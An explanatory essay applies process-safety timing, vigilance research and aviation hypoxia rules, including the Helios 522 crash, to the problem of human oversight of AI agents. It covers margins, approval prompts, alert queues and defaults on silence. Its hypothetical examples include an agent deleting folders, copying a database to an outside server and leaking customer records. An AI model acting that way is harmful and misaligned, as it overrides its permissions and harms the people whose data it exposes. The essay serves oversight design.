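# Matching AI oversight to the time a human overseer has to respond

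## The time an overseer has and the time a response takes

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person, the overseer, is responsible for noticing when the system goes wrong and for stopping or correcting it. This works only if the overseer has enough time. Some safety rules take this limit into account. Aviation's oxygen rules are based on the time of useful consciousness, which is how long a person short of oxygen can still take the right corrective action. Many trains have a vigilance device, which brakes the train if the driver doesn't periodically show signs of activity. Overseers also need enough time to respond to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks such as editing files or sending email. A single action by an agent can finish in under a second, while a course of misbehaviour may run for days.

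### Time available, response time and margin

Time available runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the last moment at which intervening still prevents the harm. Response time starts at the same first sign and has several parts. A monitor, or the overseer's own eyes, must detect the sign. An alert must go out, and the overseer must notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act. The stop then needs time to take effect, as a train needs distance to brake. The difference between the two times is the margin:

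margin = time available − response time

If the margin is negative, the harm happens before the overseer can stop it, however skilled they are. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight of AI as a similar loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and point out that the delay between a cue and the failure that follows limits what an overseer can do.

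Chemical engineers work with nearly the same quantities. Their name for the window is process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not operate. That clock starts at the failure. An overseer's clock starts at the first sign anyone can detect, and the overseer never gets back the time that passed in between. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, measure from the alarm:

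time available = (dangerous value − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

They applied this to a distillation column in the design of a chemical plant. The industry guidance they follow recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. The column's pressure alarm sounds at 0.9 bar and its design limit is 5.3 bar, so an operator would have 20 minutes only if the pressure rose no faster than 0.22 bar a minute. They simulated a blocked outlet on the column, an overheating compressor and a draining sump, and in each case the time available was well below the recommended minimum. They concluded that an alarm answered by a person would not count as protection in these cases.

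Some of their methods apply in other fields. They often could not say exactly when a vessel would fail, so they used its design limit, which tends to give too early a time. They also checked the formula against a simulation, because real processes do not change at a constant rate.

### Why the slowest response has to fit the shortest window

Comparing the average response time with the average time available hides the incidents in which the overseer responds too late. Suppose half of all incidents leave the overseer 4 minutes to respond and half leave 36, an average of 20. The overseer responds to half of them in 2 minutes and half in 18, an average of 10. On average, the overseer has 10 minutes to spare. But an 18-minute response to a 4-minute incident comes 14 minutes late, and if the two times are unrelated, this happens in one incident out of four. The proportion may well be higher, since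 faults that develop quickly can also be confusing and so take longer to respond to.

Siemens gives the engineering version of the rule in *Configuring the safety program*, a manual for its safety controllers. Engineers must always assume the maximum response time, which must be shorter than the process safety time. Many engineers go further and keep an automatic shutdown's response time under half of the process safety time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, treats this limit as a judgement about how much caution is appropriate, not as a derived figure.

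People have no rated maximum response time, so somebody has to choose the slowest plausible response. The invented figures below show how the steps add up for one overseer on an ordinary occasion and on a slow one, when the overseer has left the desk and the alert is hard to interpret.

| Step | Ordinary | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 s | 30 s |
| Alert | 5 s | 30 s |
| Notice | 20 s | 10 min |
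| Understand | 2 min | 5 min |
| Decide | 30 s | 2 min |
| Act | 10 s | 30 s |
| Stop takes effect | 10 s | 30 s |
| **Total** | **3 min 20 s** | **19 min** |

If an agent takes two seconds to delete a folder, even the ordinary response comes more than three minutes too late, and no training or better screen can close that gap. Suppose instead that the agent spends 20 minutes copying a large database to an outside server, and the harm comes only when the copy is complete. The ordinary response then leaves more than 16 minutes to spare, and the slow one leaves one minute. But if the first detectable sign appears five minutes into the copying, the overseer has only 15 minutes, and the slow response comes four minutes too late. The length of an action is therefore only an upper limit on the time an overseer has once the action has begun.

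People also fail when they have time. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says that, even in a well-designed system, an operator is typically assumed to have a one in ten chance of failing to take the correct action when it is needed. This figure is consistent with HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. Under that guidance, a company can claim that an ordinary safety alarm that depends on a person reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. A company that claims more must treat the alarm as a full safety instrumented system.

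### Before, during or after the action

A person can intervene before an AI system acts, during the action, or afterwards, and how the time they have compares with the time a response takes is different at each point. Manheim and Homewood (2025) divide the supervision of AI systems in the same way in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*.

An approval prompt is a request for a person's permission before an AI agent carries out an action. Because the action doesn't start until the person answers, they have as much time to inspect a two-second deletion as a two-hour one. The delay is usually tolerable, but not always, for instance when the action would have shut out an intruder. Approval also needs a person who actually judges the action. Manheim and Homewood warn that a human whose job is to approve a predetermined decision supplies only "a veneer of human oversight".

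Live monitoring means watching a system while it acts, with the power to stop it, and it is the form of oversight that requires the overseer to have more time than a response takes. Manheim and Homewood give a car's fuel injection as an example of a system too fast to monitor this way. Their other example is code that a language model writes for a complex system. Even the system's own developers often cannot tell what a change will do, so a person watching the changes has little to act on, however slowly they appear. Manheim and Homewood suggest automated tests or formal guarantees for such code.

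After-the-fact review means checking what a system did once it has finished. It has no deadline in the same sense, and it cannot prevent the harm it finds, but it can lead to a repair or stop the harm from being repeated. Gaube and colleagues describe longer-term oversight that uses data gathered over days or weeks to prevent future harm. Whether a check is after-the-fact review or live monitoring depends on what one counts as the action. If an agent misbehaves from Monday to Friday, a reviewer who reads Monday's log on Tuesday is too late to prevent Monday's actions but early enough to prevent most of the week's.

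### Reversible harm and harm that accumulates

A late response matters less if someone can still undo the harm. A deleted folder can be restored from a recent backup, but a secret that has reached a stranger can't be taken back, though its owner may be able to limit the consequences, for example by changing a leaked password. Manheim and Homewood give bank fraud as an intermediate case, since banks catch some of it as it happens and some later but still in time to reverse the transaction. An overseer can therefore respond usefully after a reversible action has finished, provided someone detects the error while it can still be reversed and the repair is affordable.

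Other harm builds up steadily, and then a late stop is still worth making. A rough formula covers it:

damage before the stop ≈ rate of damage × response time

One must add to this whatever happened before the first detectable sign. For example, an agent that leaks 50 customer records a second leaks 10,000 during the ordinary response of 200 seconds in the table above, and 57,000 during the slow response of 19 minutes. If the company can tolerate the loss of 1,000 records, the chemical engineers' formula gives an available time of 1,000 ÷ 50, or 20 seconds. No overseer in the example responds that quickly. A technical limit that slowed the agent to one record every two seconds would keep the loss to 570 records even with the slow response, which is within what the company can tolerate.

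### Forty agents and a queue

So far each alert has had its own overseer. Suppose instead, again for illustration, that 40 agents each raise three alerts an hour and each alert takes four minutes to review. Reviewing them all takes 40 × 3 × 4 = 480 minutes every hour, which would occupy eight people for the full 60 minutes.

Eight people are too few in practice, because alerts arrive unevenly and a team with no spare capacity cannot work off a backlog once one forms. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary randomly around four minutes, standard queueing theory gives no stable waiting time for eight people, and the queue tends to grow for as long as the shift lasts. With nine people, the average wait before anyone opens an alert is about two and a half minutes, and with ten it is under one minute. This wait counts as part of the response time. A single overseer would clear 15 of the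 120 alerts in the first hour and end it with seven hours of reviewing still to do.

Averages mislead here too, because alerts can arrive together. If one shared fault makes all 40 agents raise an alert at the same moment, eight people need five rounds of four minutes, and the last review ends 20 minutes after the alert. Process plants call this an alarm flood, which IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, defines as a rate greater than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. For steady operation, Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites an industry benchmark of no more than one alarm every ten minutes on average. Each of the eight reviewers would get two and a half alerts in that time, so meeting the benchmark would take 20 people. The benchmark is probably too strict for people who only review, since plant operators answer alarms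 on top of other work.

### The decline of sustained attention

Live monitoring can also fail because the overseer may no longer be paying attention when the sign appears. Systematic research on this problem began in the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a watch went on, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943 and built a laboratory version of the task, known as the clock test.

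In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes an experiment in which participants watched a six-inch pointer move in a circle over a plain white surface, one step each second. They had to report when the pointer skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. In other two-hour conditions, participants also either waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, or watched a second display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone.

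According to the National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more gradually. The break restored performance completely. The telephone message improved it sharply, but warning people in advance to be on high alert in the danger zone had no effect. It seems that interrupting the watch helped but stressing its importance did not. But an employer who copied Mackworth's schedule of half an hour on and half an hour off would need two people for every seat.

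Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, find that performance usually drops steeply early in a task and then levels off or declines more slowly. The starting level matters as much as the drop, because even fresh observers miss signals. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, reproduce curves from three laboratories in which observers caught roughly 67 to 85 percent of signals at the outset and between about half and three quarters by the end.

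Researchers still disagree about why observers miss more signals over time. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from its background, or more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Klein and Feltmate write that a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found this loss of discrimination to be widespread, but that later critics showed growing reluctance can look like lost discrimination when observers make almost no false reports. From the newest studies, Hemmerich and colleagues judge that reluctance and momentary lapses are more robust findings than lost discrimination. One explanation for the reluctance is that observers start out expecting too many signals and adjust to the true rate. If that is right, an overseer of a system that seldom fails will learn not to report doubtful signs.

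Researchers also disagree about how much effort can help. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, point to new experiments in which motivation and interest softened the decline. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, accept that motivation has a modest effect but argue that it cannot reliably override the limit. They cite a review of military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work that found deterioration within 5 to 15 minutes. They also acknowledge the main objection, that laboratory results do not always transfer and that experienced operators can partly compensate. This objection is fair for busy, varied jobs but weaker for someone watching a mostly reliable AI system for rare errors, a task Sharpe and colleagues consider close to the worst possible fit for human attention.

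### The default on silence

If the overseer does not answer at all, the system follows its default on silence, which is to continue, wait, stop or undo. An approval prompt normally waits unless its designer has set a time limit. A system under live monitoring normally continues, which is a problem because silence can mean that the overseer is either satisfied or absent. Undoing is common in small matters. For example, many computers return to the old display settings unless the user confirms the new ones within a few seconds.

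Stopping is often the cautious choice, but it can depend on unstated assumptions about who is nearby. Manheim and Homewood discuss a self-driving car that pulls over and awaits instructions when something fails, a design that assumes someone is there to notice. If the operator later uses the car for deliveries with nobody inside, it may stop as designed without anyone knowing it needs help. They conclude that operators have to reassess the arrangement whenever the system is used differently.

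## Oxygen rules for pilots and the seconds they allow

When an aircraft loses cabin pressure at cruising altitude, the pilots have to put on oxygen masks and descend. They have little time, and the lack of oxygen slows their response. US regulators have published figures for both the time available and the time pilots take to respond, so we can calculate the margin.

### What lack of oxygen does to a pilot

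Air is about one-fifth oxygen at any altitude where airliners fly, but its pressure falls with height. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2000), a letter written after the agency investigated a fatal Learjet crash, gives the pressure as 14.7 pounds per square inch at sea level, 10.1 at 10,000 feet and 3.3 at 36,000. As the pressure falls, less oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood. Airliners therefore feed compressed air from the engines into the cabin and usually keep it at the pressure of the open air at about 8,000 feet. This equivalent height is called the cabin altitude. If air escapes faster than the engines replace it, the cabin altitude climbs, and after a complete loss of pressure it matches the altitude of the aircraft.

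Doctors call the resulting shortage of oxygen in the body hypoxia. *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation* (Shaw, Cabre and Gant, 2021) describes how it develops. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is normally 97 to 99 percent full. It stays nearly full when oxygen pressure falls slightly, but empties more and more steeply as the pressure falls further. The heart pumps more blood and breathing speeds up, which helps supply the brain with oxygen. But faster breathing also removes carbon dioxide, and low carbon dioxide narrows the brain's blood vessels. In severe hypoxia, the lack of oxygen widens them again, but not enough to make up the shortage, and brain function deteriorates until the person passes out.

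Lack of oxygen usually impairs judgement before it causes unconsciousness. According to Shaw and colleagues, a seated person gets worse at some simple tasks between 10,000 and 15,000 feet. Between 15,000 and 20,000 feet, people become confused, fixate on one task, judge badly and sometimes feel euphoric. Above 20,000 feet, they convulse and lose consciousness. Tolerance varies widely, and some people pass out quickly at 18,000 feet.

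The NTSB adds that hypoxia can create a false sense of well-being, so pilots often cannot tell how impaired they are. They need an instrument to give them the first sign of a problem, and US rules require a cockpit warning when the cabin altitude passes 10,000 feet. Oxygen does not end the impairment immediately. In a report the NTSB quotes, a pilot had a mask on within about ten seconds but still felt very confused for the next two or three minutes.

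### The table of useful consciousness

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, publishes a table of the time of useful consciousness at different altitudes in a circular on flight above 25,000 feet. BCA's *Slow Onset Hypoxia* (2015), a business aviation magazine article, points out that the table has two columns and that the second is much more alarming.

| Altitude | Standard ascent | After rapid decompression |
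|---|---|---|
| 18,000 ft | 20–30 min | 10–15 min |
| 22,000 ft | 10 min | 5 min |
| 25,000 ft | 3–5 min | 1.5–3.5 min |
| 28,000 ft | 2.5–3 min | 1.25–1.5 min |
| 30,000 ft | 1–2 min | 30–60 s |
| 35,000 ft | 30–60 s | 15–30 s |
| 40,000 ft | 15–20 s | 7–10 s |
| 43,000 ft | 9–12 s | 5 s |

A sudden loss of pressure roughly halves the time because the body loses oxygen it already had. The gas in the lungs expands and escapes, and at high altitudes oxygen also passes from the blood back into the lungs.

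The BCA article prefers the name "effective performance time", since the figures do not show how long a person stays conscious. After the captain and a flight attendant of a Boeing 737 passed out, British investigators similarly suggested that the usual term may lead crews to assume they have longer than they do.

### Why the table is too generous

The NTSB concluded that the official guidance was "inconsistent and misleading". For 25,000 feet, one FAA circular gave 3 to 5 minutes and another gave 3 to 10, while an airline's manual for the Airbus A300 gave 1 to 2 minutes after an explosive decompression. A later FAA draft gives 2 to 3 minutes.

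The guidance was misleading because of how researchers obtained the figures. Their participants sat comfortably, expected the decompression and did a simple repetitive task, such as counting backwards from 1,000, until they could no longer do it. A pilot in a real emergency has to interpret a warning, choose among several possible causes and fly the aircraft. The table's figures therefore come from people who did not have to notice a problem or decide on a response, and who had little to understand.

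Other studies that the NTSB cites found impairment much earlier. At 15,000 feet, pilots in simulators were 20 to 30 percent worse at holding a given speed, heading or rate of climb by hand. The table allows at least 30 seconds at 29,850 feet, but when people were rapidly decompressed to that height in a 1990 experiment, a delay of only 8 seconds in supplying oxygen caused a significant drop in their blood oxygen.

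The NTSB reviewed 129 confidential reports of cabin pressure problems and found that many pilots had also used up time trying to diagnose the fault without a mask on while the cabin altitude climbed. It recommended making putting on the mask the first item on every checklist for the cabin altitude warning. The FAA had allowed airlines to leave this step off the checklist and treat it as a general policy.

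The best direct test of the table comes from a US Navy laboratory at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Phillips, Drummond and colleagues (2016), in *Hypoxia*, examined how performance declines before the table's limit. Participants breathed air mixed with extra nitrogen to imitate 20,000 feet for up to 15 minutes, 22,000 feet for up to 10, or 25,000 feet for up to 5. On another day they breathed the equivalent of sea-level air, without being told which was which. In a simple task, they pressed a key whenever an upward arrow appeared. In a choice task, the arrow could point in any of four directions, each with its own key. The researchers compared each minute of hypoxia with the same minute of normal air.

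They looked at median reaction times and then at the third quartile, which only the slowest quarter of responses exceed, because they expected hypoxia to cause occasional lapses that a median can hide. This table gives the minute in which they first reported a significant slowing and the useful time they took from the standard table.

| Simulated altitude | Sessions | Median: simple / choice | Third quartile: simple / choice | Standard useful time |
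|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 ft | 7 | 2 / none | 3 / 10 | between 10 and 15 min |
| 22,000 ft | 7 | 5 / none | 5 / 6 | 10 min |
| 25,000 ft | 8 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3–5 min |

At the two lower altitudes, people slowed down many minutes before the table's limit. The result at 25,000 feet is weaker. Participants slowed on the choice task in the second minute, but Phillips and colleagues conclude that the slowing at this altitude came no earlier than the table suggests. They attribute the weaker result to large differences between participants and the number who had to stop early.

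The study is small, and participants dropped out often enough that the researchers had to estimate 18 percent of the data at each of the two lower altitudes. They also ran a separate test for each minute and task, about 60 on the medians alone, each with a one in twenty chance of a false positive, so some of the exact minutes they report may be due to chance. A pilot who is slow to press a key may also still be able to put on a mask. The study is good evidence that performance declines well before useful consciousness ends, but it doesn't show that the table's times are wrong. The method may slightly understate how fast performance declines at real altitude, because Shaw and colleagues report that blood loses oxygen faster in real low pressure than in nitrogen-rich air at ground level.

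### When a pilot must already be wearing a mask

When pilots have so little time to act, regulators can require them to wear oxygen masks beforehand, require masks that go on quickly, or require manufacturers to design aircraft that limit exposure to low cabin pressure. US rules use all three measures, depending on the altitude.

*Oxygen Use in Aviation*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), reproduces text from section 91.211 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers US civil flying in general. Under that text, one pilot at the controls of a pressurised aircraft must wear a mask above 35,000 feet, and the mask must either supply oxygen all the time or start automatically when the cabin altitude passes 14,000 feet. Up to 41,000 feet, neither pilot needs to wear a mask if two pilots are at the controls and each has a quick-donning mask, which they must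 be able to put on with one hand within five seconds, sealed and supplying oxygen.

Airlines follow section 121.333, which has a lower threshold and requires one pilot to wear a mask above 25,000 feet. Quick-donning masks again allow an exception, up to 41,000 feet for aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats or a payload above 7,500 pounds, and up to 35,000 feet for smaller ones (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). The airline must show that its masks meet the five-second standard. The FAA's standard for the masks also requires that they not disturb the pilot's glasses or delay other emergency duties.

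| Rule | Mask needed above | With quick-donning masks | With one pilot alone at the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.211, general | 35,000 ft | 41,000 ft | 35,000 ft |
| 121.333, larger airliners | 25,000 ft | 41,000 ft | 41,000 ft |
| 121.333, smaller airliners | 25,000 ft | 35,000 ft | 35,000 ft |

The FAA created the airline exception because it reasoned that pilots should not have to wear masks for longer than was prudent. It still requires a mask above 41,000 feet because, it said, "the time element becomes much more critical" there.

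The rule in the last column changed in March 2020. Before then, if one airline pilot left the controls above 25,000 feet, the other had to wear an oxygen mask until the first came back. The FAA's *Oxygen Mask Requirement* (2020) raised that altitude to 41,000 feet. Congress had ordered the change in a 2018 law, and because the law left the FAA no discretion, the agency did not ask for public comment. Airlines supported the change and argued that a loss of pressure above 25,000 feet was extremely unlikely. The FAA also noted that International Civil Aviation Organization standards require only that pilots have quick-donning masks available at these heights.

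These reasons concern how rarely pressure fails and what other countries require, not whether a lone pilot can respond in time. In the same document, the FAA recalled that it had wanted the mask on because the remaining pilot would have to carry out several tasks immediately in an emergency, and the rule ensured that this pilot always had oxygen. At 35,000 feet, a lone pilot now has 15 to 30 seconds to respond after a rapid decompression, with no colleague who might get a mask on first. The change may still be reasonable if such events are rare enough, but it means the pilot must now act in time to get oxygen that the old rule already provided.

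Requiring pilots to wear masks in advance also works only if they comply. The NTSB found reports of pilots above 40,000 feet who had no mask on when the cabin lost pressure. *For Lack of a Mask* (Lacagnina, 2018) describes the same thing happening in a Cessna Citation, a business jet, at 43,000 feet. Discomfort may be part of the reason, and the FAA's medical researchers have studied how to make masks easier to wear.

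### How high the cabin may go, and for how long

Passengers are untrained and are not already wearing masks, so their protection depends mostly on the aircraft. Section 25.841 requires manufacturers of large aircraft to design them so that the cabin altitude stays at or below 8,000 feet in normal flight. In 2023 the FAA allowed exceptions for take-off and landing at airports above that height, where the cabin warning may also sound later to avoid needless alerts.

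Under the FAA's *Standards for Approval for High Altitude Operation of Subsonic Transport Airplanes* (1996), the cabin altitude after a failure may not exceed 25,000 feet for more than two minutes, or 40,000 feet for any length of time. A manufacturer can disregard a failure only if it shows that the failure is extremely improbable.

The two-minute limit comes from James Gaume's research on the "time of safe unconsciousness", which is how long a passenger can be unconscious from lack of oxygen without lasting brain damage, and is unrelated to useful consciousness. In *Pressurization, Ventilation and Oxygen Systems Assessment for Subsonic Flight* (AC 25-20, 1996), a circular on how manufacturers can comply, the FAA accepts that a few passengers may pass out at 35,000 feet, and that at greater heights some may pass out even with a mask on. But the pilots must stay alert enough to land.

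The 40,000-foot limit is based on how much oxygen a mask can supply to the lungs. Pure oxygen at 34,000 feet gives the lungs as much oxygen as ordinary air at sea level. At 40,000 feet it gives them only as much as ordinary air at 10,000 feet, which the FAA considers reasonable protection for the short time a descent takes.

To show compliance, a manufacturer works out the largest hole a failure could make and how quickly the cabin would lose pressure through it, then accounts for the crew's delay in responding and how fast the aircraft can descend. The failures include a burst engine and a crack that has grown unnoticed through four normal inspection intervals. A manufacturer can therefore meet the limits with a stronger structure, which keeps the hole smaller, or with a faster descent.

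Engine failures are hard to design for because a third of a rotor disc can break off and tear a hole that empties the cabin of air within seconds, raising the cabin altitude to the aircraft's own. A working group of regulators and industry found that this effectively kept new designs with engines on the wings at or below 40,000 feet. The FAA's *Regulatory Guidance on Compliance with § 25.841(a)*, a draft circular that would replace AC 25-20, has looser limits for burst engines than for other failures.

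| Cabin altitude above | Most failures | Burst engine (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 ft | never | never |
| 40,000 ft | never | 1 min |
| 25,000 ft | 2 min | 3 min |
| 10,000 ft | 6 min | 6 min |

The FAA argues that such bursts are rare, at about one per ten million engine hours in cruise, and that flying higher saves fuel. It found no record of anyone dying of hypoxia after this kind of decompression between 1959 and 1999. It also concluded that the original aim of protecting every occupant from lasting harm could not be achieved.

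FAA medical researchers exposed 29 healthy volunteers to a simulated decompression to 35,000 feet followed by a descent. Five of them (17 percent) became incapacitated, and two of the five needed artificial ventilation to recover. The volunteers spent less than 17 seconds at the simulated peak. This is consistent with the table's 30 to 60 seconds, because they remained short of oxygen during the descent. Passengers include infants, old people and people with lung disease, and the FAA treats the 17 percent as a minimum. The FAA estimates that the oxygen deficit on a three-minute descent from 45,000 feet would be about 60 percent larger than in the experiment.

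### Where the 17 seconds comes from

The delay that manufacturers add for the crew is 17 seconds. Under FAA circular AC 25-20, which the FAA still lists as active, it runs from the cabin altitude warning to the moment the crew begin to prepare the aircraft for descent, and it covers recognising the problem and putting on the mask. The descent itself begins later:

delay before descent = 17 seconds + troubleshooting + configuring the aircraft

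Troubleshooting might mean switching a valve to manual control to try to restore pressure. Configuring the aircraft might mean lowering the landing gear, which adds drag and lets it descend faster. Manufacturers may estimate how long each step takes by analysis and simulation.

The figure goes back to simulator studies that E. G. Vail of the US Air Force presented in 1956, in which three quarters of the responses took 17 seconds or less. Vail thought that a full minute would be desirable but that 17 seconds should be enough for thoroughly trained crews. Since a quarter of the responses took longer, 17 seconds is too short for a safety engineer who plans for the slowest response.

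Later data are more favourable. In a study published in 1961, G. Bennett subjected 42 pilots from the British airline BOAC to surprise decompressions. Within 15 seconds, 83 percent had their masks on, and all of them started the descent within 5 seconds of fitting the mask. According to the FAA draft, which keeps the 17-second figure, about 95 percent reacted within that time.

Bennett's pilots, however, lost cabin pressure slowly enough to react to the surprise with their judgement largely intact. Their cabin altitude rose at 30,000 feet a minute to a maximum of 30,000 feet. If it started at 8,000 feet, it would have reached 16,500 feet after 17 seconds, by which time most of them had oxygen. Pilots at 41,000 feet whose cabin lost pressure in a second or two would have to respond while their judgement was failing.

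### A budget at 41,000 feet

Both pilots of a large airliner may fly without masks on up to 41,000 feet, which makes that height the hardest test of the quick-donning mask. The official table has no entry for 41,000 feet, but interpolating between 40,000 and 43,000 feet gives about 13 to 17 seconds of useful consciousness, or about 6 to 8 seconds after a rapid decompression.

Suppose a large hole opens and the warning sounds at almost the same moment. If putting on the mask takes the permitted 5 seconds, 12 of the FAA's 17 seconds remain for recognising what has happened, though the FAA does not itself divide the time into steps. A very quick pilot might recognise it in only 3 seconds and would then have oxygen after 8. The margin is the useful time minus the time until oxygen flows.

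| Useful time at 41,000 ft | Margin with a 17 s response | Margin with an 8 s response |
|---|---|---|
| Standard column: 13–17 s | −4 to 0 s | 5 to 9 s |
| After rapid decompression: 6–8 s | −11 to −9 s | −2 to 0 s |

In the case that matters most, a pilot who takes the official 17 seconds loses useful consciousness about ten seconds before the mask is on. Even a very quick pilot has no time to spare, and would have to recognise the decompression in one second to be sure of getting a five-second mask on within 6 seconds. The times of useful consciousness also come from volunteers who were expecting the decompression.

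A pilot has much more time if the hole is small. If the cabin altitude rises at the rate in Bennett's study, it reaches only 18,500 feet 17 seconds after the 10,000-foot warning. The table allows roughly ten minutes or more at that altitude, which leaves a large margin for putting on a mask, but a pilot who looks for the fault first can still use it up.

There are also two pilots, and only one has to succeed. If each had a one in four chance of taking longer than 17 seconds, and the two chances were independent, both would be too slow in one case out of sixteen. The chances probably aren't independent, since both pilots hear the same noise, read the same instruments and may be absorbed in the same problem. A second pilot also can't help much when even 17 seconds is too long. The exception for quick-donning masks is therefore defensible mainly because very fast decompressions are rare. The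 FAA now recognises that debris from today's bigger engines can cause rapid decompression in large airliners, whose cabins it once believed held too much air to empty quickly.

Above 41,000 feet, one pilot already has a mask on, so that pilot needs no time to get oxygen. No other arrangement in the rules gives that pilot a dependable margin in a sudden decompression, and this one doesn't depend on anyone's reactions. The pilot still has to start the descent, but the deadline is now set by how long the passengers can tolerate the altitude.

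That deadline can be estimated from the two-minute limit. If the cabin altitude jumps to 41,000 feet, the aircraft has to descend 16,000 feet to bring the cabin down to 25,000. (An aircraft certified under the 1996 limits could not let the cabin reach 41,000 feet, but many older types fly that high.) If the crew act after 17 of the 120 seconds and spend no time troubleshooting or configuring the aircraft, it must descend at an average of about 9,300 feet a minute. If they take the minute that Vail thought desirable, the required rate rises by more than 70 percent, to 16,000 feet a minute. This is one reason some manufacturers now fit systems that can start the descent without the crew.

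## Crews who did not notice, and aircraft that descend by themselves

A slow leak can be harder for pilots to survive than a burst window. It can leave them many minutes to put on their masks, rather than seconds, but they may not realise that the cabin is losing pressure. Albright (2016), in *hypoxia slow onset*, writes that pilots of high-flying jets train extensively for sudden decompression, but that he has met it once in more than 35 years and knows of no aircraft lost to it. He presumably means lost through lack of oxygen, since sudden decompressions have also wrecked aircraft by breaking their structure or controls.

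### Why a slow leak is harder to notice

A large hole usually causes a bang, a rush of air and fog in the cabin, and the pilots still have a few seconds of good judgement in which to act. A slow leak may cause no such obvious signs, and as the cabin altitude climbs, the pilots lose the judgement they need to recognise what is happening.

Some people feel nothing unusual until they pass out, according to *Aircraft Accident Report* (2006) by the AAIASB, Greece's air accident investigators. The report also describes a Beech King Air that left Perth, Australia, in September 2000. As it climbed past 25,000 feet, the pilot's speech gradually became impaired, and he stopped responding to controllers. The aircraft crashed about five hours after take-off.

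Each minute without oxygen leaves a pilot less time to respond and also slows the response, because the pilot takes longer to notice, understand and decide.

People sometimes recognise the symptoms of hypoxia, but a pilot can't count on noticing a severe case while it develops. In a survey that the AAIASB cites, 45 percent of Australian army helicopter crew who had flown at up to 10,000 feet reported difficulty with calculations, and 36 percent reported mental confusion. However, they were describing mild hypoxia after the event, and the pilots among them reported fewer symptoms than the other crew.

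### Helios Airways Flight 522

On 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios Airways left Larnaca for Prague via Athens with 115 passengers and six crew. Early that morning, a ground engineer had tested the cabin for leaks, which required him to switch the pressurisation system from automatic to manual. A memory chip in the pressure controller recorded that the system was in manual during the flight, with the valve that lets air out of the cabin fixed about 12 percent open. The Greek accident investigation board (AAIASB) concluded that the switch had probably stayed in manual after the test, although the engineer said he was certain he had returned it to automatic. The pilots then missed the setting in their preflight procedure and in two checklists. The light indicating manual mode was green, a colour that does not normally signal a problem in a cockpit.

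| Time (UTC) | Time since horn | Aircraft altitude | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:07:13 | – | – | Take-off |
| 06:12:38 | 0 | 12,040 ft | Cabin altitude horn sounds |
| 06:14:11 | 1 min 33 s | 15,966 ft | Captain calls the airline's operations centre |
| 06:14 | about 2 min | about 18,000 ft | Oxygen masks drop in the passenger cabin |
| 06:20:21 | 7 min 43 s | 28,900 ft | Pilots' last radio transmission ends |
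| 06:23:32 | 10 min 54 s | 34,000 ft | Aircraft levels off |
| 07:29 | 1 h 16 min | 34,000 ft | Aircraft passes over Athens airport |
| 08:23:51 | 2 h 11 min | 34,000 ft | Two Greek F-16 fighters reach it |
| 08:49 | 2 h 36 min | 34,000 ft | A flight attendant enters the cockpit |
| 08:49:50 | 2 h 37 min | 34,000 ft | Left engine runs out of fuel |
| 08:59:47 | 2 h 47 min | 7,084 ft | Right engine runs out of fuel |
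| 09:03:32 | 2 h 51 min | ground | Aircraft crashes, killing everyone on board |

The horn sounded as designed when the cabin altitude reached 10,000 feet. But on this 737 the same horn also warns of a wrong take-off setting, such as incorrectly positioned flaps. The take-off warning sounds only on the ground, where pilots are far more likely to hear the horn, and the correct response is to pull back the throttles. The flight data recorder shows that within half a minute of the horn, the crew disconnected and re-engaged the autopilot, then pulled back the throttles and re-engaged the automatic throttle. According to the airline's dispatcher, the captain then reported a take-off configuration warning.

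The AAIASB concluded from this that the crew had mistaken one warning for the other, as other crews had done before them. It had no recording of the conversation, because the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes of the flight. It considered whether the captain, a German speaking English under stress, had understood the horn but called it by the wrong name. The aircraft kept climbing, however, and in the investigators' view neither pilot put on a mask, which counted against that explanation.

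The loss of pressure also turned on warning lights for the fans that cool the aircraft's electronics, because thin air carries away less heat. When the passenger masks dropped, another light came on in the same overhead panel. Either event could have triggered the master caution, a general warning light that prompts pilots to look for a more specific one. The crew did not cancel the master caution for 53 seconds, so the second event could not trigger it again. The captain spent the rest of the conversation on the cooling fans.

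The engineer who had tested the cabin spoke to the captain by radio. He told police five days later that he had asked the captain to confirm that the pressurisation panel was set to automatic, and that the captain had replied by asking where the cooling circuit breakers were. The AAIASB's summary of the engineer's first written account does not mention his question about the panel. If he did ask it, someone outside the aircraft had identified the fault while the captain could still talk, but the captain could not act on it. The investigators thought early hypoxia might have added to the confusion.

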